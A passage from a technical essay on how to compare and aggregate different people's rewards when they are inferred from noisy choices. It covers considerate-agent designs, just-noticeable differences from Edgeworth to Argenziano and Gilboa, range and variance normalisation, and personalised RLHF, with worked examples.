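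Now suppose that a kilowatt is worth more to one household, but the operator doesn't know which. Maximizing the Nash product still leaves each household 4 kilowatts. Maximizing the sum would cut off the smaller household if a kilowatt were worth more to the larger one, and would leave each household 4 kilowatts if it were worth more to the smaller one. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend the Nash product when the operator can't verify how much each household values a kilowatt.

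The voting rules of Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia need neither a unit nor a benchmark. For each person, they score a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less, which neither scaling nor shaping can change. If only X, Y and Z are possible, half of all lotteries over the three are worse than Z for Ana, and 60 per cent are worse than Z for Ben. Adding the two people's shares gives 1.1 for Z and 1 each for X and Y. But the scores also depend on which other options are possible. If N, which nobody wants, becomes possible too, X scores 1.31 and Y scores 1.17, so they are no longer tied.

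### An agent that considers other people

Some AI agents have to weigh other people's rewards while pursuing a task of their own. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, designed an agent that takes account of how it leaves the world for those who act after it. When the agent finishes in state s', it receives an additional reward of

γα Σ P(V) V(s').

Each V is a possible value function of someone who will act next, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient" set by the designer. In another version, the agent considers only the lowest V(s'). A third version replaces V(s') with the smaller of V(s') and V(s₀), where s₀ is the agent's starting state. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off.

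They also tested agents that act at the same time as others. Two agents in a simulated workshop each need the only key to make a box. Every step costs 1, and the second agent loses a further 100 if it never gets the key. The first agent can keep the key, return it on its way out, or let the second agent use it first:

| First agent's policy | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Best when α is |
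|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | −24 | −123 | Below 1/90 |
| Return the key | −25 | −33 | Between 1/90 and 1 |
| Let the other go first | −33 | −25 | Above 1 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the policy changes when the caring coefficient α reaches 1/90. Letting the other go first lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 and raises the second's by another 8, so the policy changes again at α = 1. If we doubled the second agent's rewards, its behaviour would stay the same, but the thresholds would fall to 1/180 and 1/2. A first agent with α = 0.6 would then let the other go first instead of only returning the key. The caring coefficient therefore has no meaning until we fix the unit of the other agent's reward. In the simulation, the designers knew both rewards.

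Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may have very different scales. They suggest that the caring coefficients could correct for this, although the right values may be hard to find. Shaping causes a separate problem that no choice of positive coefficients can solve in general.

Suppose an agent can finish its task by diverting a river, which would cause a flood that forces the resident of town A to live in town B. The resident's value would fall from 10 to 8 under the original reward but rise from 5 to 8 under the shaped one. With the version that penalises only harm, the agent loses 2α under the original reward (ignoring the discount) and nothing under the shaped reward. Raising α can't restore the penalty, because it would multiply a loss of zero. With the version based on average value, the agent gains 3α from the flood under the shaped reward.

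In Ana and Ben's case, shaping could not change how the sum ranked the options, because every option started from the same state. Here the agent chooses the state from which other people start. That choice also determines which potential is subtracted from their values, so shaping can change the ranking.

The version for agents that act at the same time avoids this by adding α times the other person's reward at every step, instead of their value at the end. Shaping that person's reward with a potential Φ then shapes the agent's reward with αΦ, which doesn't change the agent's best policy if both use the same discount factor.

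However, the agent may still need to know rewards that behaviour can't reveal. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from the earlier paper in which Alice loses 20 when someone walks over her flowers. An agent with a caring coefficient of 0 for Alice takes the short cut through her garden. With a coefficient of 1, it walks round, and with a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 on a fence to keep others out too.

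Suppose we had to infer Alice's reward instead, and people walked through her garden on half of all days whatever she did. She would behave the same way if her reward were −20 on those days and 0 on the others, or 0 on those days and −20 on the others. An agent that tried to help her by maximising the second reward would walk through her garden every day. If Alice could buy a fence, her choices would show how much she dislikes trampled flowers compared with the price of the fence, but not compared with how much Bob dislikes a longer walk.

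The table shows which of these quantities survive changes that the other person's behaviour can't reveal, when the observer doesn't know β.

| Quantity | Changes with scaling | Changes with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's value in the final state | Yes | Yes |
| The fall in their value between the initial and final states | Yes | Yes |
| Which of several people has the lowest value | Yes | Yes |
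| Their loss from one policy instead of another, from the same state | Yes | No |
| The ratio of two such losses for the same person | No | No |

Behaviour defines only the last row completely, and a designer can't use it alone to set the agent's trade-off between its own reward and someone else's. Alamdari and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores other people's rewards and considers only which tasks they will still be able to start. Neither scaling nor shaping affects this measure. But it weights each task by how likely someone is to attempt it, so a rarely needed task has little influence on the agent, even if people would lose a great deal if they couldn't do it.

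## Using choice noise as the common unit

An analyst who fits a reward to each person's choices with β = 1 and then adds the results has already compared those people. Each fitted reward is the person's true reward multiplied by their true β, so the sum of the fitted values is

β₁V₁ + β₂V₂ + … + βₙVₙ,

where Vᵢ is the true value of a policy to person i. Each person's weight in this sum is their β. Two people's gains count as equal if they would shift the odds of each person's choices by the same factor, so the sum treats one unit of Ana's choice noise as equal to one unit of Ben's.

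In Ana and Ben's choice between X and Y, this sum favours X. If Ana's true β is 4 and Ben's is 1, it favours X because it gives her reward four times the weight of his. Analysts may make this comparison by accident, but some economists have defended it on principle.

### Just-noticeable differences

Someone holding two similar weights can't always tell which is heavier. Psychologists define the just-noticeable difference (JND) as the smallest increase that a person detects with a fixed probability, typically 75 per cent.

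The same definition works for rewards. If someone picks the better of two options 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. Log-odds equal β times the reward gap, so the JND in reward is

δ = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.1/β.

Dividing a reward gap by δ gives the number of JNDs it contains. This number equals the gap fitted with β fixed at 1, divided by 1.1. Adding up people's rewards fitted with β = 1 therefore ranks the options the same way as adding up their JNDs and giving each JND equal weight.

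| | Ana, if her β is 1 | Ana, if her β is 4 | Ben, if his β is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap between X and Y | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| JND in reward | 1.10 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Gap in JNDs | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Ana's gap is 1.8 JNDs on either account, so an analyst who counts JNDs doesn't need to know her β. Ben's gap is slightly less than one JND because he picks Y only 73 per cent of the time.

### From Edgeworth to Ng

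The idea of using such differences to compare people dates from the nineteenth century. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth wanted to calculate which arrangements produce the most happiness. He faced the objection that pleasure has no unit, and proposed the just perceivable increment as one. Two years earlier, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, he had suggested that such increments, "of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable".

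Edgeworth called the equality of these increments "a first principle incapable of proof". He compared it to the assumption in probability theory that cases we can't distinguish are equally likely. Total happiness then depends on the intensity of pleasure, its duration and the number of people who feel it. We can time the pleasure and count the people, but Edgeworth admitted that intensity was harder to measure, because "atoms of pleasure are not easy to distinguish and discern".

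The economist Armstrong (1951) also treated the smallest perceptible difference in welfare as a standard unit for comparing people. In 1975, Yew-Kwang Ng used an axiom about majorities to derive that these units are equal across people. The axiom requires society to prefer x to y if at least half of the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x. A person's preference counts only if it is strong enough for them to notice, and the axiom has a slightly different form for odd numbers of people.

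Suppose a change gives Ana and Ben gains of slightly more than one JND each, and Carla and Dev losses of slightly less than one JND each. Carla and Dev don't notice their losses, so by the axiom the change is an improvement. If the gains are slightly less than one JND and the losses slightly more, the change makes things worse. If social welfare varies continuously, gains and losses of exactly one JND must therefore leave it unchanged.

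A second change gives Ana and Carla one JND each and takes one each from Ben and Dev. Welfare again stays the same. After both changes, Ana has gained two JNDs, Dev has lost two, and Ben and Carla are back where they started. We could have chosen any pair in place of Ana and Dev, so society must value two JNDs equally whoever receives them.

### Luce's semiorders

A JND can also be defined from preferences, without reference to pleasure. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. Most people are indifferent between a cup of coffee with no sugar and the same cup with one grain, between one grain and two, and so on. If indifference were transitive, they would not care how much sugar was in their coffee.

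Luce's solution was the semiorder, in which a person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where u is their utility and δ is a positive threshold. If we count a preference only when someone makes the same choice more than 75 per cent of the time, Ana prefers X to Y and Ben is indifferent.

A semiorder contains more information than a ranking, because we can count thresholds. If x is more than four thresholds above y, and y is at most two above z, the first gap is larger than the second. This holds for every utility function that represents the person's choices with the same threshold, although the functions can still differ in how they rise within a single step of size δ.

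Multiplying both u and δ by the same positive number changes no preference, so the semiorder does not determine the scale of utility, just as noisy behaviour does not when β is unknown. The semiorder measures each person's utility in units of their own JND. Treating one person's JND as equal to another's requires a further argument. Luce and Raiffa, in their 1957 book, criticised Goodman and Markowitz's earlier proposal to compare people this way.

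### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, gave a new argument for equating JNDs. They consider n people who each receive a bundle of goods and care only about their own bundle. Person i has a semiorder with utility uᵢ and threshold δᵢ. Society has a semiorder over allocations of the goods, with utility u₀ and threshold δ₀. All utilities are continuous, and every person can always be made noticeably better or worse off.

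Their main axiom, Consistency, concerns two allocations that differ only in one person's bundle. Society must prefer the first allocation to the second if and only if that person prefers their bundle in the first. The "if" part requires society to respect a preference that affects nobody else, and the "only if" part requires it to ignore any difference the person doesn't notice.

Argenziano and Gilboa proved that Consistency holds exactly when u₀ is a continuous function that rises with each person's utility and satisfies

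u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ

on every grid of allocations that differ by a whole number of JNDs for each person. The constant c can differ between grids. Each person's weight is therefore proportional to 1/δᵢ, the inverse of their JND.

The main step of the proof shows that raising anyone's utility by one JND raises society's utility by one social JND. Suppose we raise Ana's utility by exactly her threshold and leave everyone else's bundle unchanged. Ana has no preference, because a preference requires a difference greater than the threshold. By the "only if" part of Consistency, society has no preference either, so u₀ rises by at most δ₀. If we raise Ana's utility by slightly more, she prefers the new bundle and society must too, so u₀ rises by more than δ₀. Since u₀ is continuous, a gain of one JND for Ana must raise u₀ by exactly δ₀.

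The same reasoning applies to Ben, whatever Ana has. If Ana gains three JNDs and Ben loses two, we can make the change one JND at a time. Society's utility rises by 3δ₀ and falls by 2δ₀, for a net gain of δ₀. Society's utility is therefore a sum, even though Consistency does not assume addition. The theorem thus fixes the ratios between weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves free.

The theorem is less precise between grid points. Suppose that choosing X instead of Y gives Ana 1.8 JNDs and takes 0.9 from Ben. This must raise u₀, because both of them do better than if Ana gained 1 and Ben lost 1, which would leave u₀ unchanged. The rise must be less than 2δ₀, because both do worse than if Ana gained 2 and Ben lost nothing, which would raise u₀ by 2δ₀. The weighted sum gives a rise of 0.9δ₀, but the theorem allows any value between 0 and 2δ₀, so society might or might not prefer X. The range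 can be much wider with many people. If a policy makes each of 1,000 people lose half a JND, it lowers u₀ by somewhere between 0 and 1,000δ₀.

Argenziano and Gilboa suggest narrowing this range by applying Consistency at every probability threshold above 50 per cent and adding axioms to connect the thresholds. As the threshold approaches 50 per cent, the JNDs shrink and the grid becomes finer. In the Boltzmann model, the JND at a threshold p is ln(p/(1 − p))/β, so the ratio between two people's JNDs is the same at every threshold. The weights are then always proportional to β, as in the sum of rewards fitted with β = 1.

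The weights depend mainly on the "only if" part of Consistency. Without it, society could multiply any of the weights by any number greater than 1 and still respect every preference that affects only one person. It could also use a rule that is not a sum. Someone who thinks society should sometimes care about differences a person overlooks can therefore reject the weights.

### Weighted and unweighted sums

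Argenziano and Gilboa call their result weighted utilitarianism and Ng had called his unweighted, but Ng explains in a 2024 comparison that they are the same rule. Argenziano and Gilboa let people's JNDs have different sizes on the original utility scales, then divide each person's utility by that person's JND before adding. Ng first rescales each person's utility so that a JND equals 1, then adds without weights.

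In the table above, if Ana's β is 4 and Ben's is 1, we can give her gap of 0.5 four times the weight of Ben's, or fit both people with β = 1 and weight them equally. Ana's preference counts twice as much as Ben's either way. Whether an unweighted sum treats them equally depends on whether a JND is the right unit.

Ng also points out that Consistency is convincing only when people care just about their own private goods. If Ana's bundle includes a loud stereo, changing her bundle can hurt Ben even if his stays the same. Ng would instead hold everyone else's utility fixed, which gives the same sum even when there are public goods or people care about each other. We would then need more than choice data to apply the axiom. Ng also notes that even for private goods, market data are usually too coarse to reveal JNDs, so researchers would have to run experiments.

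### Judgements that the rule matches

The rule's main attraction is that, in principle, it requires only choices, without lotteries, response times or tasks with known rewards. It also does not require comparisons of levels, such as whether one person's misery is as bad as another's, so in Sen's classification it gives unit comparability. Argenziano and Gilboa present this as an answer to a textbook view that economists can compare people's gains and losses only by an act of faith.

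The rule also agrees with some widely shared moral judgements, such as that a disabled driver should have the parking space nearest the entrance. Argenziano and Gilboa explain this by the number of JNDs in the walk. Suppose a disabled driver notices every extra 50 metres and another driver only every 200. A space 400 metres closer is then worth eight JNDs to the disabled driver and two to the other.

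Progressive taxation is another of their examples. An extra dollar a day is noticeable to someone who is starving, but hardly to someone who spends $500 a day. If people can just notice a 5 per cent change in their daily spending, going from $100 to $200 is worth about 14 JNDs, while going from $500 to $600 is worth fewer than 4. The rule therefore favours moving money from the richer person to the poorer, if the transfer has no other costs. Argenziano and Gilboa derive this judgement from psychology and the principle of "one person, one jnd", whereas other economists would have to assume it.

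In both examples, people differ in how much a metre or a dollar matters to them, and we can easily imagine that they choose equally carefully. If they do, the number of JNDs increases with how much is at stake, so the rule gives the expected answer. But if the disabled driver is in pain and chooses hurriedly, the JND will be larger and the parking space will seem to matter less.

### Does noise measure what is at stake?

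Suppose Ana's β is 1 when she is rested and 0.5 when she is tired. She would gain 2 more units of reward from X than from Y in either case, and Ben's choices stay the same.

| | Ana rested | Ana tired |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's β | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of choices for X | 88% | 73% |
| Ana's JND in reward | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Ana's preference for X, in JNDs | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Ben's preference for Y, in JNDs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
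| Option with the higher sum | X | Tie |

Tiredness halves the weight given to everything Ana cares about. If she were any more tired, the sum would favour Y, even though X would benefit her just as much. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of her rested and tired choices would find that she picks X 81 per cent of the time and infer a gap of 1.3 JNDs. Her influence on the sum would therefore depend on how tired she was when interviewed.

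One possible reply is to use only Ana's rested choices. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, argues that choices made under stress, drunkenness or emotional upset can be mistakes, and that a person's welfare should count instead of their mistaken preference. The analyst could also correct the tired choices by assuming that the stakes are the same and doubling the fitted rewards. But the analyst has to decide which state is normal, and can't infer that from choices alone. A carer who is always in a hurry may make no rested choices. Ana may also be more careful than Ben by temperament, even when both are rested.

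Another reply is that people take more care when more is at stake, so carelessness is evidence of a weak preference. This may often be true, but it would make the JND a distorted measure. If Ana took twice as much care over a decision that mattered twice as much to her, her log-odds would be four times as high, and the rule would count the decision as four times as important.

The choice of a 75 per cent threshold also matters when people make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose Ben has the same β as Ana but answers one question in five at random. His JND is 1.26 times hers at a threshold of 60 per cent and 1.33 times hers at 75 per cent. At 90 per cent he has no JND, because his random answers keep his accuracy below that level. Someone who never makes a mistake has a JND of zero and would get infinite weight. Argenziano and Gilboa exclude this case by assuming that every JND is positive.

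Even one person's JNDs may differ in importance. In discussing Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, Dzhafarov and Colonius note that the subjective equality of JNDs is a postulate. Ng (1996), in *Happiness Surveys*, suggests that a barely noticeable improvement in a house may be worth far more than one in a cup of coffee because people live in a house for years. In the Boltzmann model, the person then has a lower β when choosing houses. If attention also varies between questions, no single JND describes that person's choices.

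Ng also objects that people can notice a difference without caring about it. For example, he can distinguish many shades of paint on his fence but may not mind which one is used. This objection applies to just-noticeable differences in perception but not in preference, because someone who doesn't care about the shade will show no consistent preference for one.

Pleasures differ in duration, so Ng suggests using as the unit a just-noticeable pleasure that lasts for a just-noticeable time. A researcher could measure this unit with a simple pleasure, such as the difference in taste between two equally fattening ice creams, and then ask people how many times greater other pleasures are. Ng tried a questionnaire based on just-perceivable increments on 41 graduate students in Beijing. The students first received about an hour of explanation, which Ng accepted could have affected their answers.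 This approach may correct some errors in the unit, but it relies on people's reports as well as their choices.

### Should the more discerning person get more?

In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng treats comparisons of utility as judgements of fact, and the claim that society should maximise total utility as a value judgement. Carelessness and the difference between houses and coffee cast doubt on just-noticeable differences (JNDs) as a measure of strength of feeling. Even if JNDs measured it perfectly, one could still object to giving more to people who have more JNDs.

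Argenziano and Gilboa discuss such a case themselves. Two people each get a bottle of wine, but one bottle is excellent and the other is ordinary. A connoisseur notices many JNDs between the wines, while the other person notices few, so the rule gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. This seems unfair, particularly if the connoisseur developed a fine palate by being able to afford good wine.

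They reply that the example ignores future gains. The layperson could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, so giving them some now might gain society more JNDs in the long run. In their model, one excellent bottle today raises a person's sensitivity tomorrow from A to A + B(1 − e⁻¹), where B measures their ability to learn. A bottle gives ln 2, or 0.69, JNDs per unit of sensitivity.

Suppose there is one excellent bottle on each of two days. The connoisseur has a sensitivity of 1 and nothing left to learn, so giving them both bottles produces 1.39 JNDs. The layperson starts at zero. If B is 4, giving the layperson both bottles produces 1.75 JNDs, all on the second day, so under the rule the layperson gets both. If B is 3, it produces 1.31, and the connoisseur gets both. The reply therefore helps people who learn quickly. Someone who can never learn to tell the wines apart still gets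 only the ordinary one, which may be acceptable for wine but is harder to defend for education or medical care.

Edgeworth accepted unequal shares. He defined a person as having more capacity for happiness if they get more pleasure from the same means, and from the same increase in means. To maximise total happiness, society should give each further unit of means to whoever gains most from it. People with equal capacities then receive equal shares, and those with greater capacities receive more. He expected nearly equal shares for everyone only in a famine, because no refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation.

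Edgeworth also believed that capacity for pleasure rises with a being's place in the evolutionary order. Baccini (2025) argues that Edgeworth's anti-egalitarian conclusions came from maximising total pleasure across individuals whose capacities he had ranked in this way, not from an abstract principle of justice. Edgeworth thought one could already roughly discriminate between people's capacities, so his conclusions about who should get more depended on prejudices about who felt more, as well as on maximising the total.

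Ng defends the sum against the broader complaint that it neglects the worse off. He argues that an extra dollar already counts for more when it goes to a poor person, because it brings them more utility, so giving extra weight to their utility as well would count the same consideration twice. This answers people who only want to help those with low incomes, but not people who think a JND matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly, because they disagree with Ng about how to distribute utility itself.

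Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom would let society take a cent from someone who doesn't notice the loss and give it to someone who notices the gain. They think this involves a kind of deception. Ng replies that the transfer is also an improvement under their own rule. The transfer does raise u₀, but if the rise is smaller than δ₀, their society is indifferent to it.

Neither axiom supports taking a cent from each of a thousand people to make one person noticeably richer. Ng's axiom requires at least half of the people to gain, and Consistency applies only when one person's bundle changes. The full sum would include the small losses, so if each donor lost a hundredth of a JND, the transfer would be worthwhile only if the recipient gained more than ten JNDs.

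A defender could also stop claiming that jnds measure how much people have at stake, and instead treat "one person, one jnd" as a principle of fairness, like one person, one vote. Evidence that Ana cares just as much when she is tired would then no longer refute the rule. But the defender would have to explain why it is fair to halve her influence when she is tired, since no ordinary voting system does that.

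## Normalising by range, spread or a shared good

An analyst needs a unit other than Ana's choice noise to keep her influence from shrinking when she is tired. One approach rescales each person's values so that some feature of them, such as the gap between the best and worst options, is the same size for everyone. Another measures everyone's values in units of a good they all want, such as money. These rules can give different results even with two people and three options.

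Suppose Z is now an option that Ana dreads and Ben likes as much as X, instead of the earlier compromise. In noise units, with β set to 1, Ana's values for X, Y and Z are 2, 0 and −8, and Ben's are 0, 1 and 0. Both prefer Y to Z, so neither would propose Z. The table shows how strongly each person feels about the choice between X and Y, and which option has the highest total, under each of four rules.

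| Rule | Ana's preference for X over Y | Ben's preference for Y over X | Highest total | Highest total without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise units | 2 | 1 | X | X |
| Equal range | 0.2 | 1 | Y | Tie |
| Equal variance | 0.46 | 2.12 | Y | Tie |
| Average probability of being preferred | 0.38 | 0.35 | X | X |

### Equal range

The equal-range rule gives everyone's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. The score of option x for person i is

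(uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ),

and the group chooses the option with the highest total score. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that it is the only rule for preferences between lotteries that meets a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to Arrow's second condition, which they no longer use to stop the group from responding to how strongly people feel. If we can compare people only through their preferences, then the evidence that Ana prefers X to Y more strongly than Ben prefers Y to X must come from how they both rank other options.

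Ana is indifferent between Y and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of X and a 20 per cent chance of Z, so Y scores 0.8 for her. Getting X instead of Y is worth as much to her as a 20-percentage-point increase in her chance of the best outcome, while for Ben, getting Y instead of X is worth the full 100 points. Doubling all of Ana's values also doubles her range, so her scores stay the same. An analyst can therefore calculate the scores from lotteries, or from noisy choices with an unknown β, and Ana has the same influence whether she is tired or rested.

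*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) derives the rule from Harsanyi's theorem and one further axiom. Karni and Weymark define the strength of a preference as the difference in these scores. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, the axiom requires society to be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, social utility is a weighted sum of the scores. If switching lotteries raises Ana's score by d, lowers Ben's by d and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the sum changes by w_A·d − w_B·d. The axiom requires this change to be zero, so the weights are equal. Karni and Weymark assume that people's preferences differ enough for such a pair of lotteries to exist for any two people.

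The proof is sound, but the definition of strength already contains the comparison between people. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this is a normative assumption and that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. Someone choosing between a slightly better and a slightly worse lunch gets the same range as someone whose life is at stake.

The rule's result also depends heavily on which options are listed. Without Z, Ana and Ben each have a gap of 1 between X and Y, and the totals tie. Adding Z stretches Ana's range and breaks the tie in Ben's favour, although neither person has changed their mind about X or Y. Adding a fourth option, V, worth −9 to Ben and 0 to Ana, reverses the result, with totals of 1.9 for X and 1.8 for Y. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence the decision by adding options that nobody would choose.

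Extreme options are also the hardest to measure from choices. Ana would pick Z over Y about once in 3,000 choices if Z is worth −8, and once in 160,000 if it is worth −12. Researchers could hardly tell these values apart with an ordinary survey, but her preference for X over Y, normalised by range, is 0.2 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. They could estimate the value of Z much faster by offering her lotteries between X and Z.

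In a Markov decision process, the analyst must divide by the range of the values of whole policies from one starting state, not by the range of the rewards. Shaping subtracts the same amount from each of those policy values, so their range stays the same, but it can change the range of the rewards. In the example of two towns, the yearly rewards ran from −2 to 1 originally and from −5 to 2.5 after shaping, so an analyst using the range of the rewards would divide by 3 in one case and by 7.5 in the other, for the same person.

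### Equal variance

The equal-range rule depends only on the two most extreme options. The equal-variance rule divides each person's utility by its standard deviation σᵢ across all the options, giving the score uᵢ(x)/σᵢ. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends this rule, mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. That problem has the same form, since each theory has its own unit of value. The paper judges rules by a principle of "equal say", which requires each theory or person to have the same influence over decisions in general.

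Sen objected that equal range is only one of several rules that look fair. Sen's example of another was to set each person's worst option to 0 and scale their values to sum to 1, which would make Ana's preference for X over Y 0.11 instead of 0.2. The paper argues in reply that some of these rules are less fair than they look. Under the rule in Sen's example, a person whose values were exactly the reverse of Ana's would have 1.5 times her influence and would win every dispute with her. Equal range and equal variance would both give the two people equal influence.

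The argument against equal range applies when people's values are distributed differently. Suppose Carla and Dev face 100 options. Carla values half of them at 0 and half at 1. Dev values one at 0, one at 1, and the rest at either 0.45 or 0.55, in equal numbers. Both have a range of 1, but in a typical disagreement the options differ by 1 for Carla and 0.1 for Dev, so she nearly always wins. If we instead divide each person's values by their standard deviation, these differences become 2 and about 1.2. Carla still has the advantage in a typical disagreement, but a much smaller one, and Dev has the advantage whenever his best or worst option is at stake.

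The paper also gives two formal versions of equal say and shows that equal variance follows from each under reasonable assumptions, while every other rule it considers follows from only one. It tentatively concludes that equal variance is the best rule of this kind.

To calculate a variance, however, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each option. The table above gives Z the same weight as X and Y. If Z has a weight of 1 per cent, Ana's preference rises from 0.46 to 1.5 and Ben's falls from 2.1 to 2.0. The paper proposes weighting options by how likely the decision-maker thought they were before seeing any evidence. Those probabilities differ from person to person, so an analyst comparing people has to impose one set on everybody.

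The analyst must also decide whether to normalise separately for each decision. If a decision has only two equally weighted options, normalising this way gives everyone who prefers one to the other the same gap between them, however strong their preference. Equalising range and equalising variance then both reduce to majority voting, which can produce cycles. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every rule of this type can produce such cycles if it is applied separately to each decision.

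Normalising once, across every decision a person might face, avoids the cycles and allows some decisions to matter more to a person than others. But the analyst then needs to know how each person values almost everything. The paper acknowledges that this is often impractical, but it offers this as a standard for what is right, not a procedure for everyday use.

One can defend equal variance as a fair way to share influence without believing that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The paper distinguishes these two claims, and its authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how the strengths of people's preferences truly compare. If one person cares more about everything, the rule leaves that out by design.

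### The average probability of being preferred

Another rule scores an option by how often a person would prefer it to the alternatives:

sᵢ(x) = the average, over the other options y, of the probability that person i prefers x to y.

Ana prefers X to Y 88 per cent of the time and to Z almost always, so X scores 0.94 for her. Y scores 0.56. For Ben, X scores 0.38 and Y scores 0.73. The totals are about 1.32 for X and 1.29 for Y.

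When all the gaps are small, the score rises by about a quarter of the gap in noise units, so the rule agrees with adding noise units. When the gaps are large, each probability is close to 0 or 1, and the score becomes the share of other options the person likes less. The rule then resembles the voting rules of Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia.

It is sensitive both to β and to how many times an option is listed. If Ana is tired and her β halves, the totals become 1.25 for X and 1.36 for Y, so the group switches to Y. The group also switches if we list Z twice, because the totals are then 1.38 for X and 1.44 for Y. Ana hardly ever prefers Z to X or Y, so a second copy adds nothing to the difference between her scores for them. Ben prefers Y to Z more often than he prefers X to Z, so the copy raises his score for Y more than his score for X. Equal range doesn't have this problem, because listing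 an option twice doesn't change anyone's range.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used these scores to correct for differences in reward scale between users. Its method, VPL, converts a few of a user's comparisons into a list of numbers z that describes the user. A single reward model r(s, z) then predicts each user's preferences, and a single policy learns to serve users with different z. The learned rewards had vastly different scales for different z, which made the shared policy harder to train and obscured where users disagreed.

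Poddar and colleagues illustrate the problem by noting that rewards of 100 and 50 for two states fit a comparison as well as rewards of 50 and 0. The gap is 50 in both cases, so the example shows that comparisons leave the reward free to shift by a constant, not that they leave its scale free. Fixing β at 1 determines the scale in principle. But the simulated users in the paper's maze task preferred whichever position was closer to their goal, and if such answers never contradict each other, the size of the fitted rewards depends on details of the training.

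In the maze, policies from a standard reward model, which assumes that all users want the same thing, went to the wrong goal. VPL reached each user's goal about as often as a method given the true goals, and replacing the rewards with average preference probabilities improved its performance further. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean made performance much worse. This is probably because adding a constant to a user's rewards doesn't change the preferences they imply, so the mean can be close to zero or negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the user's preferences.

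Rescaling mattered less in other tasks. When a robot arm had to move a box to a user's preferred place, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as using probabilities. In two household tasks, the robot made a single decision and picked the location with the highest reward, so it didn't need rescaling.

Poddar and colleagues gave each user a separate policy and measured success one user at a time. Their results therefore support using the scores to stabilise training, but don't test whether a score of 0.9 means the same for two people. The language-model experiments, which used the older models GPT-2 and Llama 2, don't test this either, because they measured how often the reward model picked the response that the user preferred, which doesn't depend on scale. Raj's PEBS (2026) has since estimated each rater's scale from numerical scores, which raises the separate question of how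 people use numbers.

The scores can also misrepresent a single person's preferences. Ana would accept a gamble between X and Z in place of Y only if the chance of X were above 80 per cent. An agent that maximised her average preference probability would accept it at 60 per cent. Z is far worse for her than Y, but its score can't fall below zero, so the agent underestimates the risk. Normalising to equal range or equal variance only shifts and stretches a person's utility, so it leaves that person's choices between lotteries unchanged.

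### A shared good as the unit

If everyone wants money, or a shorter journey, we can measure their other preferences by what they would give up to satisfy them. In units of the good, person i's preference for x over y is

(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / mᵢ,

where mᵢ is the value to that person of one more unit. Both the numerator and the denominator contain the person's β, so it cancels, just as it does in the value of time.

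If a pound is worth 0.5 noise units to Ana and 0.1 to Ben, she would pay £4 to have X instead of Y, and he would pay £10 to have Y. The sum of these amounts favours Y. The rule is appealing in practice because Ben could compensate Ana with £5, and both would be better off than with X. Without compensation, the comparison depends on whether a pound matters equally to both. If Ben is rich, and a pound really matters five times as much to Ana, her £4 is worth as much as £20 of his, and X is the better choice.

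Money is therefore a good unit for deciding what people would agree to trade, but not for comparing how much they have at stake. Any other shared good has the same weakness. For example, a minute saved may matter more to a parent who is late for school than to someone with a free afternoon.

### Common units without a common good

Caradonna and Raines generalise the idea of a shared good. Instead of adding pounds, they allow any transformation φₜ that turns an outcome x into "x plus t units". Adding zero units must leave x unchanged, and adding s units and then t units must be the same as adding s + t. The transformation is a common unit for a group if

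uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i and every outcome x where the transfer is possible. An analyst can describe such a transformation without knowing anyone's utility, as one can describe giving everybody a pound.

A common unit exists only if everyone benefits from some small change. If X and Y are the only options, any shift in probability that helps Ana hurts Ben, so no common unit exists for them. Adding Z makes several possible:

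| One unit shifts probability | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana's preference for X over Y, in this unit | Ben's preference for Y over X, in this unit | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Z to Y | 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | Y |
| From Z, one-sixth to X and five-sixths to Y | 8.33 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.2 | Y |
| To Y, 70% of it from X and 30% from Z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | X |

The gains are in noise units per unit of probability. In the last row, Ana loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 because X becomes less likely and gains 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 because Z also becomes less likely. Her net gain is 1, the same as Ben's, so this unit gives Ana and Ben the same relative weights as noise units do. The second row gives them weights in a ratio of 10 to 1, as equal range does.

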